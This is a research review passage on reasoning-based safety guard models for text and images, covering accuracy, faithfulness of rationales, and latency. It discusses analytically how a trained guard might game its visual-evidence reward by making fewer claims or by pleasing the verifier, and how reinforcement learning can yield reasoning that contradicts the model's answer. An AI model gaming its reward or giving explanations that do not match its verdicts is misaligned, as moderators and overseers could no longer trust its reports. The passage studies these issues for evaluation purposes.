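On prompts, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard leads by 2.8 points. Na attributes nearly all of this gap to two "image-only" test sets, and suggests that the cause is poor image perception, which reasoning can't fix. But one of the two sets, SPA-VL, pairs each image with a written request. Weighted by the number of samples, the set that is actually image-only accounts for about 47% of the gap, SPA-VL for 35% and text for 18%.

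The distinction matters because written reasoning might help a guard relate a request to the image that comes with it. SPA-VL tests this ability poorly, however, because its requests are probably all harmful, in which case a guard can score well just by flagging more of them. If they are all harmful, the reasoning guard caught 76% of them and ResponseGuard caught 70%.

The perception hypothesis has some support. ResponseGuard's average precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on test sets with images, while its recall fell much less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. It flagged too many images, which could happen if it could not tell what they showed. Na also fitted a simple classifier to the internal state of the reasoning guard just before its verdict. The classifier ranked a harmful input above a harmless one 90.9% of the time for text, but only 75.0% for inputs with images.

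Na hypothesizes that the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that converts an image into vectors, is the cause. He kept ResponseGuard's encoder frozen during training and says the reasoning guard's encoder was frozen too. But Liu and colleagues describe full-parameter fine-tuning, which would ordinarily include the encoder. Na did not test a version with an unfrozen encoder.

The Eco scores are a reason to doubt that perception explains everything, because a guard's score on images can change by several points without a change of base model. Eco differs from the main guard only in how reinforcement learning rewards length. On images alone, Eco scored 4.1 points lower at 3 billion parameters and 6.0 points lower at 7 billion, while its text scores barely changed. The loss is about as large as ResponseGuard's 5.4-point deficit on the same images. Longer reasoning chains might help the guard describe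 a picture more fully, or the different reward might have changed how readily it flags images.

### Has the guard already decided?

Na argues that the chain has little effect because the guard settles on a verdict before writing it. Let *ŷ*₀ be the verdict the guard would give from the input alone and *ŷ* its verdict after the chain. If the two agree with high probability,

$$\Pr[\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

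then the chain can correct a mistaken first verdict on at most a share *ε* of inputs. Training could produce this agreement, because the guard learns from chains that were written to support a known label.

He also makes an argument from information theory. The guard generates its chain from the input, so the chain contains no evidence about the case that was not already in the input or the model. In symbols, the information that the chain *R* gives about the correct label *Y*, once the input *X* is known, is zero:

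$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

Na points out that this does not rule out a benefit. Writing out the steps of a long multiplication adds no information to the two numbers, but it makes the answer easier to find. Experiments are needed to show whether moderation works the same way.

Na measured the stability of the verdict in two ways. In the text study, he had the reasoning guard write several chains of reasoning for each input and took a majority vote of their verdicts, which changed the final verdict on 5.08% of inputs. He also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates a verdict from the model's internal state. He fitted it to the state at the verdict, then applied it to states near the start and middle of the chain. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the verdict.

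For the image-and-text study, he drew five chains per input from GuardReasoner-VL 3B. Two chains for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of pairs on text and 7.8% on images. The correlation between a chain's length and the correctness of its verdict was −0.03. At the point of the verdict, about 6% of the model's attention (the weight it gives earlier tokens when producing the next one) fell on the image, compared with 47% if it had been spread evenly over the input.

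The resampling tests compare verdicts reached after different chains, never with a verdict given without a chain, so they do not measure *ε*. Suppose a guard would pass the VLM's answer about ibuprofen if it had to give a label immediately, but flags the answer whenever it reasons first, because every chain it writes mentions that ibuprofen poisons dogs. Resampling would show no disagreement, even though the chain corrected the verdict in every run.

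A low average can also hide a large effect on ambiguous inputs. If all the disagreement on images came from a fifth of the inputs, two chains for the same input in that group would lead to different verdicts 39% of the time, close to the 50% maximum that random verdicts would produce. The guard's verdict would then depend largely on which chain it wrote, in the cases where reasoning is supposed to help. Na's results don't show how the disagreement is distributed.

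The probe comes closer to detecting an early decision, but it has a similar weakness. An average of 0.67 at both points could mean that the guard's judgement stayed the same on every input, or that it moved towards "harmful" on some inputs and away from it on others. The change on each input would be more informative. The earliest reading is also taken after the reasoning chain has begun.

The correlation with length doesn't show that reasoning is useless either. A guard may write more about difficult inputs, where it also makes more mistakes, and this could hide a benefit from the extra reasoning. GuardReasoner-VL's reward makes this pattern more likely because it favours longer chains when the labels are wrong.

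Sreedhar and colleagues tested length more directly by training guards on reasoning chains of different lengths for the same inputs. Guards trained on one-sentence chains of about 15 tokens and guards trained on chains of about 300 tokens both averaged 84.1 F1 on standard benchmarks. This is better evidence that long chains are unnecessary for those benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether one sentence is better than none.

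The written reasoning may contribute a lot to the verdict even if the guard pays little attention to the image when giving it. If the guard has already written "the photo shows a bottle of ibuprofen", it can use that sentence instead of attending to the photo again. A better test would measure attention to the image while the guard writes its description. Na himself cautions that attention alone can't prove that the guard ignored the image.

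Experiments that alter the chain would be more decisive. Researchers could make the guard answer before its first reasoning step, stop its reasoning partway, or replace a sentence about the drug with a false one, and see whether the verdict changes. The case that chains have little effect on accuracy also relies heavily on the two papers that Na wrote alone. He tested one family of reasoning guards, but he has released his code, so others can check the results.

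### Learning from explanations without writing them

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained guards that can give a verdict with or without writing out their reasoning first, so the two parts of the gain can be separated. Half of the training examples included a reasoning chain and half had only labels, with a marker at the start of the prompt to select the mode.

The team tested the guards on standard benchmarks and on two sets with custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail includes rules such as a ban on tax advice. CoSA describes situations in which the usual rules don't apply, such as a film project that allows graphic descriptions.

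| Base model and test | Trained on labels only | Two-mode guard, no chain | Two-mode guard, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: standard | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: DynaGuardrail | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: CoSA | 81.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B: standard | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B: DynaGuardrail | 84.4 | 86.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B: CoSA | 81.8 | 79.7 | 84.2 |

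On the standard benchmarks, training Llama on reasoning chains raised F1 by 1.5 points, and having it write a chain at inference added nothing. Training raised Gemma's F1 by 0.9 points, and writing a chain added another 1.4. On CoSA, writing a chain added 3.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Gemma. On DynaGuardrail, it lowered F1 for both models.

The gain on CoSA makes sense because its policies can contradict the rules a guard learned in training. A guard that labels a graphic film scene immediately may rely on a learned association between violence and harm. Writing out its reasoning first gives it a chance to apply the new rule. DynaGuardrail's policies overlap more with the training taxonomy, so the guard may have less to work out. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated training runs of the two-mode guards.

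Training on explanations could help a guard that doesn't write them when it gives a verdict, because learning to predict their text may teach the model to represent details that a label leaves out. This would fit with *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, which found that correct answers emerged at earlier layers.

CoLaGuard replaces written reasoning with internal computation. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) first trained Llama models to write the reasoning chains in the text GuardReasoner corpus. They then replaced the written steps one at a time with latent steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input without choosing a word. After the final training stage, the guard takes six latent steps and then writes its labels.

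The model learned to read word vectors, so a raw internal state is an unfamiliar input. Sai and colleagues therefore blend two vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}(h_{t-1})$$

Here *h* is the previous internal state, and *e*-pred is an average of the vectors of likely next words, weighted by probability. The share *α* falls from 1 to 0.6 early in the latent training. The loss covers only the remaining text and the labels, so the latent steps have no target wording. Training changes them only through their effect on predicting that text and those labels.

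CoLaGuard 8B averaged an F1 of 83.78 over prompts and responses, compared with 83.77 for a version of GuardReasoner 8B that writes out its reasoning chains. Without the blending, the average was 81.82. This is strong evidence that a guard trained on explanations can match a reasoning guard on these benchmarks without writing any text before its labels.

Sai and colleagues also varied how many latent steps the finished guard could take.

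| Latent steps | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 |
| 2 | 82.31 |
| 4 | 82.43 |
| 6 | 83.78 |

They conclude that the steps perform useful computation. But part of the loss could arise because the guard was trained with six steps and does badly when some are missing. Training a separate guard for zero steps would give a fairer baseline. The study also lacks a label-only guard trained on the same examples, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

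Later work on latent reasoning offers similar evidence. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took finished GuardReasoner models and trained them further to replace their written reasoning with latent steps. The resulting guards take 1.6 to 3.3 steps on average, depending on model size. Their mean F1 over three tasks, including refusal detection, was 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than GuardReasoner's. Some of that gain may come from the additional training, which GuardReasoner did not receive.

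A guard may even be able to identify the evidence for its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a latent guard that lists the words that make a prompt unsafe. In six of nine test settings, it did this better than the reasoning guard used to train it.

### When the answer has to be worked out

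Na expects reasoning chains to help most when a decision takes several steps, such as when a policy's rules interact. Much of the harm in standard benchmarks is easier to recognize. In his text study, a single score computed from LeanGuard's internal state ranked a harmful input above a harmless one 92.6% of the time, which leaves little for step-by-step reasoning to add. The gains on CoSA are consistent with this explanation.

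Compositional harm should also fit this pattern, but none of these studies reports a comparison of models built on the same base using a test set of such cases. The closest evidence comes from an image-editing model that has to refuse impossible requests, such as drawing a path through a maze with no solution.

*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares two versions of this model with the same starting point, training set and settings. One version's training data replaces the reasoning about why a request is impossible with generic refusals that mention neither the image nor the instruction.

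| Measure | With reasoning | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible requests refused, all | 93.0% | 80.1% |
| Impossible maze requests refused | 96.0% | 41.3% |
| Other impossible requests refused | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| Possible requests wrongly refused | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Reasoning increased correct refusals and reduced wrong ones, so it did more than make the model stricter. The largest gain was on mazes, where the model has to trace the paths to find out whether a request is possible. However, the version without reasoning comes from a single training run, and judging whether a request is possible is different from judging whether it is harmful. A guard model that classifies a rooftop photo paired with "I want to embrace the new world" also has to combine image and text, but this depends more on knowledge of people than on tracing paths.

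## Are the stated reasons true, and do they match the verdict?

Written reasoning adds little accuracy on standard text benchmarks, but a moderator reviewing a flagged message may still want to know why the guard flagged it. For that purpose, the reasons have to be true and support the verdict.

The dog owner's question about ibuprofen shows three ways a rationale can fail. The right verdict on the VLM's answer is "harmful". If the rationale says the photo shows a bottle of vitamins, it contains a visual error. If it describes the photo correctly but calls the answer harmful because it encourages people to abuse drugs, it contains an attribution error, since the danger is to the dog. If it explains that the dose could poison the dog but ends with the label "unharmful", the rationale and the verdict don't match. A moderator can spot a mismatch from the text alone, but has to look at the image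 to find a visual error.

### Two scores for false reasons

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured visual and attribution errors on four collections of memes. Harm-C has 3,544 memes about COVID-19, Harm-P has 3,552 about US politics, MAMI has 11,000 for studying misogyny, and PrideMM has 5,063 about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Every meme has a harmfulness label. Depending on the collection, finer annotations cover the target of the attack, the type of misogyny or the meme's stance.

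The researchers compared eight methods of producing rationales against a plain prompt for a VLM to describe the image, explain its reasoning step by step and then give a verdict. Three of the methods add steps in text. U-CoT+, for example, turns the meme into a written description and reasons from that. The other five let the model inspect parts of the image, mostly by cropping or zooming. The researchers used five open Qwen VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

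The visual evidence score (VES) follows *FaithScore* (2023), a method for checking what VLMs write about images. A language model discards the opinions and guesses in a rationale and splits the descriptions into small factual claims. A VLM then checks each claim against the image. For a rationale *r* with *n* claims *e* about an image *I*, the score is

$$\text{VES}(r, I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I)$$

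where *s* is 1 if the image supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rationale for the dog owner's photo contains five claims: there is a bottle, the bottle is white, it stands on a table, a dog sits beside it, and the label reads "vitamins". If only the claim about the label is false, the VES is 4/5, or 80%. All claims count equally, even though the claim about the label matters most for the verdict.

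The safety attribution score (SAS) combines three error rates. In over-flagging, the guard flags a harmless meme and its rationale attributes a harm to it. In under-flagging, the guard passes a harmful meme and its rationale finds no harm. In mis-attribution, the guard correctly flags a harmful meme but gives the wrong target, type or stance. With *H* for each rate,

$$\text{SAS} = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\left(H_{\text{over}} + H_{\text{under}} + H_{\text{mis}}\right)$$

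With the plain prompt on PrideMM, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had error rates of 10.3%, 13.0% and 45.1%, which give an SAS of 77.2%. Because the SAS is based on the average of the three rates, it doesn't show how uneven they are. Nearly half of the correct "harmful" verdicts in this test came with the wrong attribution.

### Better verdicts without better reasons

Thyme, one of the methods that inspect the image, had the highest accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL 7B on all four collections, but its reasons did not improve in the same way.

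| Collection | Accuracy: plain prompt | Accuracy: Thyme | VES: plain prompt | VES: Thyme | SAS: plain prompt | SAS: Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 66.4 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Harm-P | 56.9 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 72.0 |
| MAMI | 71.4 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| PrideMM | 60.2 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 65.3 |

On PrideMM, accuracy rose by 14.4 points while the attribution score fell by 7.4. Wang and colleagues trained Thyme for this task with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas the plain prompt used the model as released. The training evidently improved the model's verdicts but not its explanations.

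Accuracy and the visual score, VES, diverge more with U-CoT+. With Qwen3.5-27B on Harm-C, it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 68.1% but lowered the VES from 71.8 to 51.4. One likely reason is that the model reasons from a written description of the meme, so a mistake in the description can affect every later step.

A larger model was much better at explaining what made memes harmful, but no better at describing them. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-VL 32B had a slightly lower VES than the 7-billion-parameter version on every collection, but its SAS was 7 to 14 points higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, which is true of the visual errors but understates the gain in attribution.

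The same gap between answers and reasons appears in other visual tasks. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on finding differences between two images. Some models correctly detected that the images differed but identified the wrong difference, such as a change of position when only the colour had changed.

### Where visual errors arise

Wang and colleagues sorted the claims into three groups: what is in the image, its attributes, and how the things in it relate to one another. The attribute group covers only colours and counts, and other attributes fall in the group for what is in the image. Errors were more common in attributes and relations. Errors about relations matter for moderation because a relation, such as who is threatening whom, often determines whether an image is harmful.

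Misidentifying what is in an image may be rarer, but it can be more damaging. In one published example from Harm-C, a man holds a bottle of bleach under the caption "Sir... it's time for your medicine". Thyme identified the bleach as cough drops and judged the meme to be a harmless political joke.

Models seldom zoomed in when given the option, although doing so should reduce such mistakes. With DyFo, a method that lets the model decide when to inspect the image more closely, Qwen2.5-VL 7B used a tool on 21% to 28% of memes, depending on the collection. It selected a focused crop on only 12% to 15%, even though any crop covering less than 85% of the original image counted as focused.

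Infrequent tool use can't be the whole explanation. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL used tools on 51% to 66% of memes, the most of any tested model, but its VES was still lower with DyFo than with the plain prompt on all four collections. A model also has to choose the right part of the image and describe it correctly.

### TCG-RL and its reward

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to write rationales that fit the image better. They call the method Tool-Contrastive Grounding Reinforcement Learning (TCG-RL). Before training, the original model writes one rationale for each meme without using any tools, and the researchers store its VES as a reference. During training, the model can crop, resize and rotate the image. Each new rationale earns a bonus or a penalty that depends on how its VES, *F*, compares with the reference:

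$$R_{\text{TCG}} = \lambda \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } F - F_{\text{ref}} > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } |F - F_{\text{ref}}| \leq \epsilon \\ -1 & \text{if } F - F_{\text{ref}} < -\epsilon \end{cases}$$

Here *λ* sets the size of the bonus, and *ε* is the margin by which a rationale's VES must exceed the reference to get it. If the reference is 0.75 and the margin is 0.05, a rationale with a VES of 0.90 gets the bonus and one with 0.78 does not. The total reward also has terms for the format, the correct verdict and the grounding of the rationale. Training uses GRPO with eight outputs per meme.

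The table gives the average over the four collections.

| Method, all with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy | VES | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.7 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 70.4 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Thyme | 74.2 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| TCG-RL without the bonus | 72.3 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| TCG-RL | 74.4 | 96.3 | 81.0 |

On Harm-C, TCG-RL raised the VES from 73.3 with the plain prompt to 94.5, and its accuracy was close to Thyme's. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy but slightly lowered both rationale scores. That result is relevant to GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard, whose GRPO rewards also ignore the content of the reasoning chain.

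The bonus formula doesn't check whether the model used a tool, although Wang and colleagues present the bonus as a reward for useful tool use. A rationale that beats the reference without a tool earns the same bonus. The reference also comes from the untrained model, so later improvements may have nothing to do with cropping. The bonus may simply strengthen the reward for a higher VES. Comparing the trained model's rationales with tools switched on and off would show how much the tools contribute.

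### How much the scores prove

The rise in VES is probably larger than the real improvement, because the same procedure supplied both the training reward and the final score. The model could learn to produce rationales that the verifying VLM tends to accept, even when they are wrong. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, also belongs to the same family as the models it checks and may miss the same errors. A different verifier, or people comparing the rationales with the memes, would be a more independent test.

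A model can also raise its VES by making fewer claims. For example, one that gets eight of ten claims right scores 80%. If it made only the four claims it was most sure of, and all four were right, it would score 100% but tell the moderator less. VES measures precision but not recall, so it doesn't penalize a model for leaving out an important object. *FaithScore* had already found that an answer's length and the number of objects it mentions could affect a model's score.

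The bleach meme is an example. TCG-RL correctly flagged it, but its rationale mentions only "a political figure and a product". The rationale avoids Thyme's mistake about cough drops by not naming the bleach, the fact a moderator would most need. Wang and colleagues describe the new rationales as more concise but don't report how many claims they contain, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from omission.

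In other cases VES is too strict. In one published example, it penalizes a rationale for correctly naming Chris Barrie as the actor who plays a character in *Red Dwarf*, because the image contains no credit. Memes often depend on such knowledge, and VES penalizes a guard for stating it.

Two of the three parts of the attribution score, over-flagging and under-flagging, largely repeat the guard's classification errors. By their formulas, both require a wrong verdict, and a rationale for a wrong verdict will usually agree with it. Based on the formulas alone, Thyme's greater accuracy should have raised its SAS, which makes its lower score more notable.

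However, the language model that judged the rationales was given a different standard. It was told to count over-flagging only when no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation, and under-flagging only when the rationale admits clearly harmful content and then explains it away. A guard that never notices the harm therefore makes no under-flagging error. The published rates seem to follow these instructions. With the plain prompt on Harm-C, Qwen3-VL 8B got 35% of its verdicts wrong, but its over-flagging rate was 10.4% and its under-flagging rate was 1.3%. ZoomEye, another method that inspects the image, had no under-flagging errors with Qwen3.5-27B, although about half of its verdicts were wrong.

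Wang and colleagues also computed SAS only on rationales without visual errors, to keep the two problems separate. That may leave few rationales to judge. At the plain prompt's VES of 75.7 on PrideMM, only 11% of rationales with eight claims would be free of errors if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more rationales, but each method is still scored on a different set of memes, so Thyme's lower SAS could partly reflect harder memes. The results therefore suggest that accuracy and good attribution don't always go together, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

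None of this tests GuardReasoner-VL or ProGuard directly. The study covers memes rather than conversations, and the methods in it are general visual reasoning techniques or harmful-meme detectors. But the two guard models have similar base models and rewards to these methods, so there is little reason to assume that their rationales are much more reliable.

### When the rationale and the verdict part

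Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied mismatches in guards for text. They argue that a guard has to carry out a written policy, so its rationale should apply the policy correctly and its verdict should follow from the rationale. A language model scores each of these from 1 to 10, and a weighted average gives the overall consistency score:

$$S = \lambda\, S_{\text{policy}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{verdict}}$$

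Suppose a rationale correctly applies a rule against dangerous medical advice, but the guard then labels the answer "unharmful". The researchers call this mismatch under-enforcement. If the rationale gets 9 for policy and the verdict gets 1, the overall score with equal weights is 5. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports a harmless reading but the guard flags the content anyway.

Both failures occurred after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on rationales. Wang, Chu and colleagues chart how often the failures occurred, but their tables give only average scores, which can hide rare contradictions. An average of about 9.4 could mean that most outputs have small gaps, or that 93% of outputs score 10 and 7% score 1.

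Two studies of models that reason about images measured how often the reasoning matches the answer. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked three people to judge each output of a hateful-meme detector. The rationale supported the verdict in 96% of outputs after ordinary GRPO, and in all of them after the researchers' own training method. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found that 26.1% of outputs contradicted themselves when a model trained with GRPO answered questions about the positions of objects. In one case, the model reasoned towards "lamp" but answered "box". The studies differ in task, judge and number of possible answers, so neither gives a reliable estimate for a guard like GuardReasoner-VL.

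Reinforcement learning can make mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer more common. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO made answers more accurate but less consistent with the reasoning. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a model's reasoning pointed to moving a golf ball to the tee but its answer was that the player should hit it. The likely cause is a reward that does not depend on the content of the reasoning, and GuardReasoner-VL uses such a reward.

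### Training the verdict to follow the reasons

ConsisGuard tries to fix mismatches in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, which was given the correct label, as GPT-4o was for GuardReasoner-VL. Wang, Chu and colleagues add a filter that keeps only rationales whose consistency score passes a threshold. This removes rationales that cite the wrong rule or don't support the label.

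The second stage works on the model's internal activity. The researchers identify attention heads, small components that combine information from different tokens, and trace which ones most affect the rationale and which most affect the verdict. They summarize the activity of each group as a vector, *v*-R for the rationale and *v*-Y for the verdict. Training then moves both vectors towards reference values, marked with a star, from examples with high consistency:

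$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v_R - v_R^* \rVert^2 + \lVert v_Y - v_Y^* \rVert^2 + \eta\, \lVert (v_Y - v_R) - (v_Y^* - v_R^*) \rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes differences in how the two vectors have drifted, and it is zero when both have drifted by the same amount in the same direction. It is meant to preserve the link between reasoning and verdict.

The table shows average F1 and average consistency for versions of Qwen2.5 7B. DPO, or direct preference optimization, is an alternative method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

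| Version | F1: prompts | F1: responses | Consistency: prompts | Consistency: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Filtered rationales only | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Internal alignment only | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Both stages (ConsisGuard) | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |
| DPO | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 | 9.71 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from the filtered rationales. Internal alignment without them produces about the same consistency on prompts but an F1 more than 5 points lower, so a guard's verdicts can closely match its reasoning and still be wrong fairly often. Adding alignment to the filtered rationales raises consistency by about 0.3 points.

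That last gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. A second table in the same paper lists the untrained model's consistency on prompts as 8.39 instead of 8.02, although its F1 scores are the same in both tables. DPO also has higher consistency than ConsisGuard, with slightly lower accuracy. Wang, Chu and colleagues respond that preference training improves only surface consistency, because it does less to align the internal vectors. But ConsisGuard trains directly on those vectors, so comparing them favours ConsisGuard, just as VES favours TCG-RL.

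The language model that scores whether the verdict follows from the rationale is also told to deduct points for each missed type of harm and to require a rationale for a harmless verdict to rule out every possible harm. A short rationale that clearly supports its verdict could therefore get a low score. Wang, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may inherit the scoring model's biases and that broader human validation would help.

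Kancheti and colleagues treat consistency as a requirement the model must meet while it maximizes accuracy. During training, they measure how often the reasoning supports the answer and how accurately it describes the image. If either average falls below a set level, that measure gets more weight in training, then less once the model recovers. This reduced contradictions from 24.5% to 1.7% and improved accuracy over ordinary GRPO. They score consistency only on correct answers, because a model could otherwise meet the requirement by giving wrong answers with matching reasons. Their results are for spatial questions, but the same design could apply to a guard.

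### Relying on the explanation

A moderator can use a rationale as a list of things to check. If it describes a bottle of ibuprofen, the moderator can check the photo for one. The moderator also has to look for anything important the rationale leaves out, such as the bleach. Reading the rationale before looking at the image could make such omissions harder to notice, although none of these studies tested how moderators use rationales.

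An operator could automatically compare each rationale with its verdict and send contradictions to a person. This check needs only text and would catch the dog owner's "unharmful" label. But it would miss an output that describes the ibuprofen as a vitamin and labels the answer harmless, because the false description agrees with the verdict.

An explanation that agrees with its verdict isn't necessarily very useful either. Raters found that every verdict in *ExPO-HM* followed from its rationale, but they gave the rationales an average of only 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for rationales from ordinary GRPO. Mei and colleagues got better results when they trained the model to identify the type of attack and the group it targeted before training it to choose between hateful and harmless. With their full method, the F1 for naming the target rose from 64.5 to 77.2 on one set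 of memes. These finer labels address attribution errors more directly than checking whether the rationale fits the picture.

A wrong attribution can confuse a user's appeal. A platform may correctly remove a meme but misidentify the group it attacked when telling the author why. The author can then refute the stated reason without showing that the removal was wrong. A reviewer should therefore judge the meme again under the policy, not just check the guard's explanation. Similarly, operators who count violations using the categories named in rationales could get wrong totals even when most removals are right.

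## What does reasoning cost in delay and in control over strictness?

Written reasons give moderators something to check, but they delay every verdict. Operators usually want to choose how readily a guard flags messages, and a guard that reasons first gives them less control over this.

### Why longer chains take longer

A language model can read its whole input in a single pass, but it writes its output one token at a time. A label-only guard needs one pass and perhaps a few more for the label. A reasoning guard needs an extra pass for every token of its chain, and it cannot start one until it has finished the one before. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na compares the two costs. If *C*(*n*) is the computation for one pass over *n* tokens and the chain has *T* tokens, the ratio is

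$$\frac{(T+1)\,C(n+T)}{C(n)} \gtrsim T+1$$

As Na points out, this overstates the difference because it assumes that the guard reprocesses everything at every step. In practice, models use key-value caching, which stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that each step processes only the newest one. With a 1,000-token input and a 238-token chain, the guard then processes 1,238 tokens, 24% more than the input alone. But generating the chain still takes 238 steps, and at each step the GPU has to load the whole model from memory to produce a single token. Most of the delay comes from these steps, which leave much of the GPU's computing power idle.

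Na measured the delay on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. GuardReasoner-VL 3B wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard, his label-only guard, took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times faster. An image adds 88 milliseconds. If that comes on top of the 67.6, ResponseGuard takes about 156 milliseconds for a message with an image and is only about 65 times faster.

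Sai and colleagues timed text guards on an H100, a faster data-centre GPU. The last column below gives the cost of running a million checks one at a time, based on both sets of timings.

| Guard | GPU | Tokens written | Time per check | GPU-hours per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | A6000 | 238 | 10.12 s | 2,811 |
| ResponseGuard 2B | A6000 | 0 | 0.07 s | 19 |
| GuardReasoner 3B (text) | H100 | 282 | 3.80 s | 1,056 |
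| GuardReasoner 8B (text) | H100 | 289 | 4.41 s | 1,224 |
| CoLaGuard 8B (text) | H100 | 13 | 0.34 s | 95 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (text) | H100 | 4 | 0.11 s | 31 |

Delay also depends on hardware and software. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning guards took about 43 milliseconds per token on the A6000 and 13 on the H100. On the H100, the 8-billion-parameter guard took only 13% longer per token than the 3-billion-parameter one, although it has more than twice as many parameters to load. This suggests that much of the time was fixed software overhead, which faster serving software could reduce.

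An operator would also run the million checks in batches, where the GPU loads the model once per step and uses it to extend many chains together. Suppose it handles 32 chains at once and each step takes twice as long. The million checks would then need about 176 GPU-hours instead of 2,811, but each user would wait 20 seconds instead of 10. ResponseGuard can also process inputs in batches, though it probably gains less, because reading a whole conversation in one pass already keeps the GPU busier. Batching therefore narrows the price gap between the two guards but doesn't shorten the wait for a chain.

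### Checking an answer while it streams

A guard that checks the prompt runs once, before the VLM starts to answer. Checking the answer is harder because most chatbots stream it, displaying the text as the model writes it. If the guard waits for the complete answer, the user may already have read the harmful part. The operator could hold the text back until the guard has finished, but then the user waits for both the whole answer and the guard.

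The alternative is to check the answer repeatedly as the VLM writes it. In the dog owner's case, the VLM might start with a harmless sentence about what ibuprofen is, then give the number of tablets in the next sentence, where the guard should stop it. At the speed Na measured, GuardReasoner-VL 3B would take about two minutes in total to check a 12-sentence answer after every sentence. ResponseGuard would take less than a second for text.

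Na tested ResponseGuard by running it after each completed sentence of an answer. The guard read the request, any image and the answer so far, and stopped the answer if the probability of harm reached a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer. But the guard also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

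That error rate would be unacceptable in most products. If 10 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, the guard would stop nine or ten of them and 282 harmless ones, so about 97% of its interruptions would be mistakes. The rate is high partly because the guard checks the answer again after every sentence, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Ten independent checks with a false-positive rate of 3.3% would interrupt 28.5% of benign answers. Real checks aren't independent, since each one includes the earlier sentences, but the risk still grows with the length of the answer.

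A higher threshold should reduce false alarms. Raising it to 0.56 only slightly lowered the share of harmful answers the guard interrupted, to 94.3%. Na does not report how many benign answers the guard interrupted at that setting, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful answers is unknown.

Na attributes the early stops to harmful answers revealing their content in the first sentence or two. But at that point the guard has little to read except the request, so it may be reacting more to a harmful question than to the answer. Streaming refusals of harmful requests through the guard would help separate these explanations, because a guard that judges the answer should let the refusals finish.

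Na concludes that no reasoning guard can run after every sentence at interactive speed. This clearly holds for chains of 238 tokens on his hardware, but it is less certain for short chains. ProGuard's chains average 52 tokens, which would take about 0.8 seconds to generate at the speed the 8-billion-parameter text guard reaches on an H100. People usually need several seconds to read a sentence, so a guard like this might check sentences faster than people read them, although it would have to write a new chain for each one.

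### Cheaper reasoning

The simplest saving is a shorter chain. GuardReasoner-VL's Eco version, which gets no reward for lengthening a chain beyond a low cap, gave Liu and colleagues these results:

| Version | F1, 3B | Tokens, 3B | F1, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 77.65 | 213.3 | 78.33 | 208.3 |
| Eco | 77.27 | 187.3 | 77.22 | 180.1 |
| Relative reduction | 0.5% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 13.6% |

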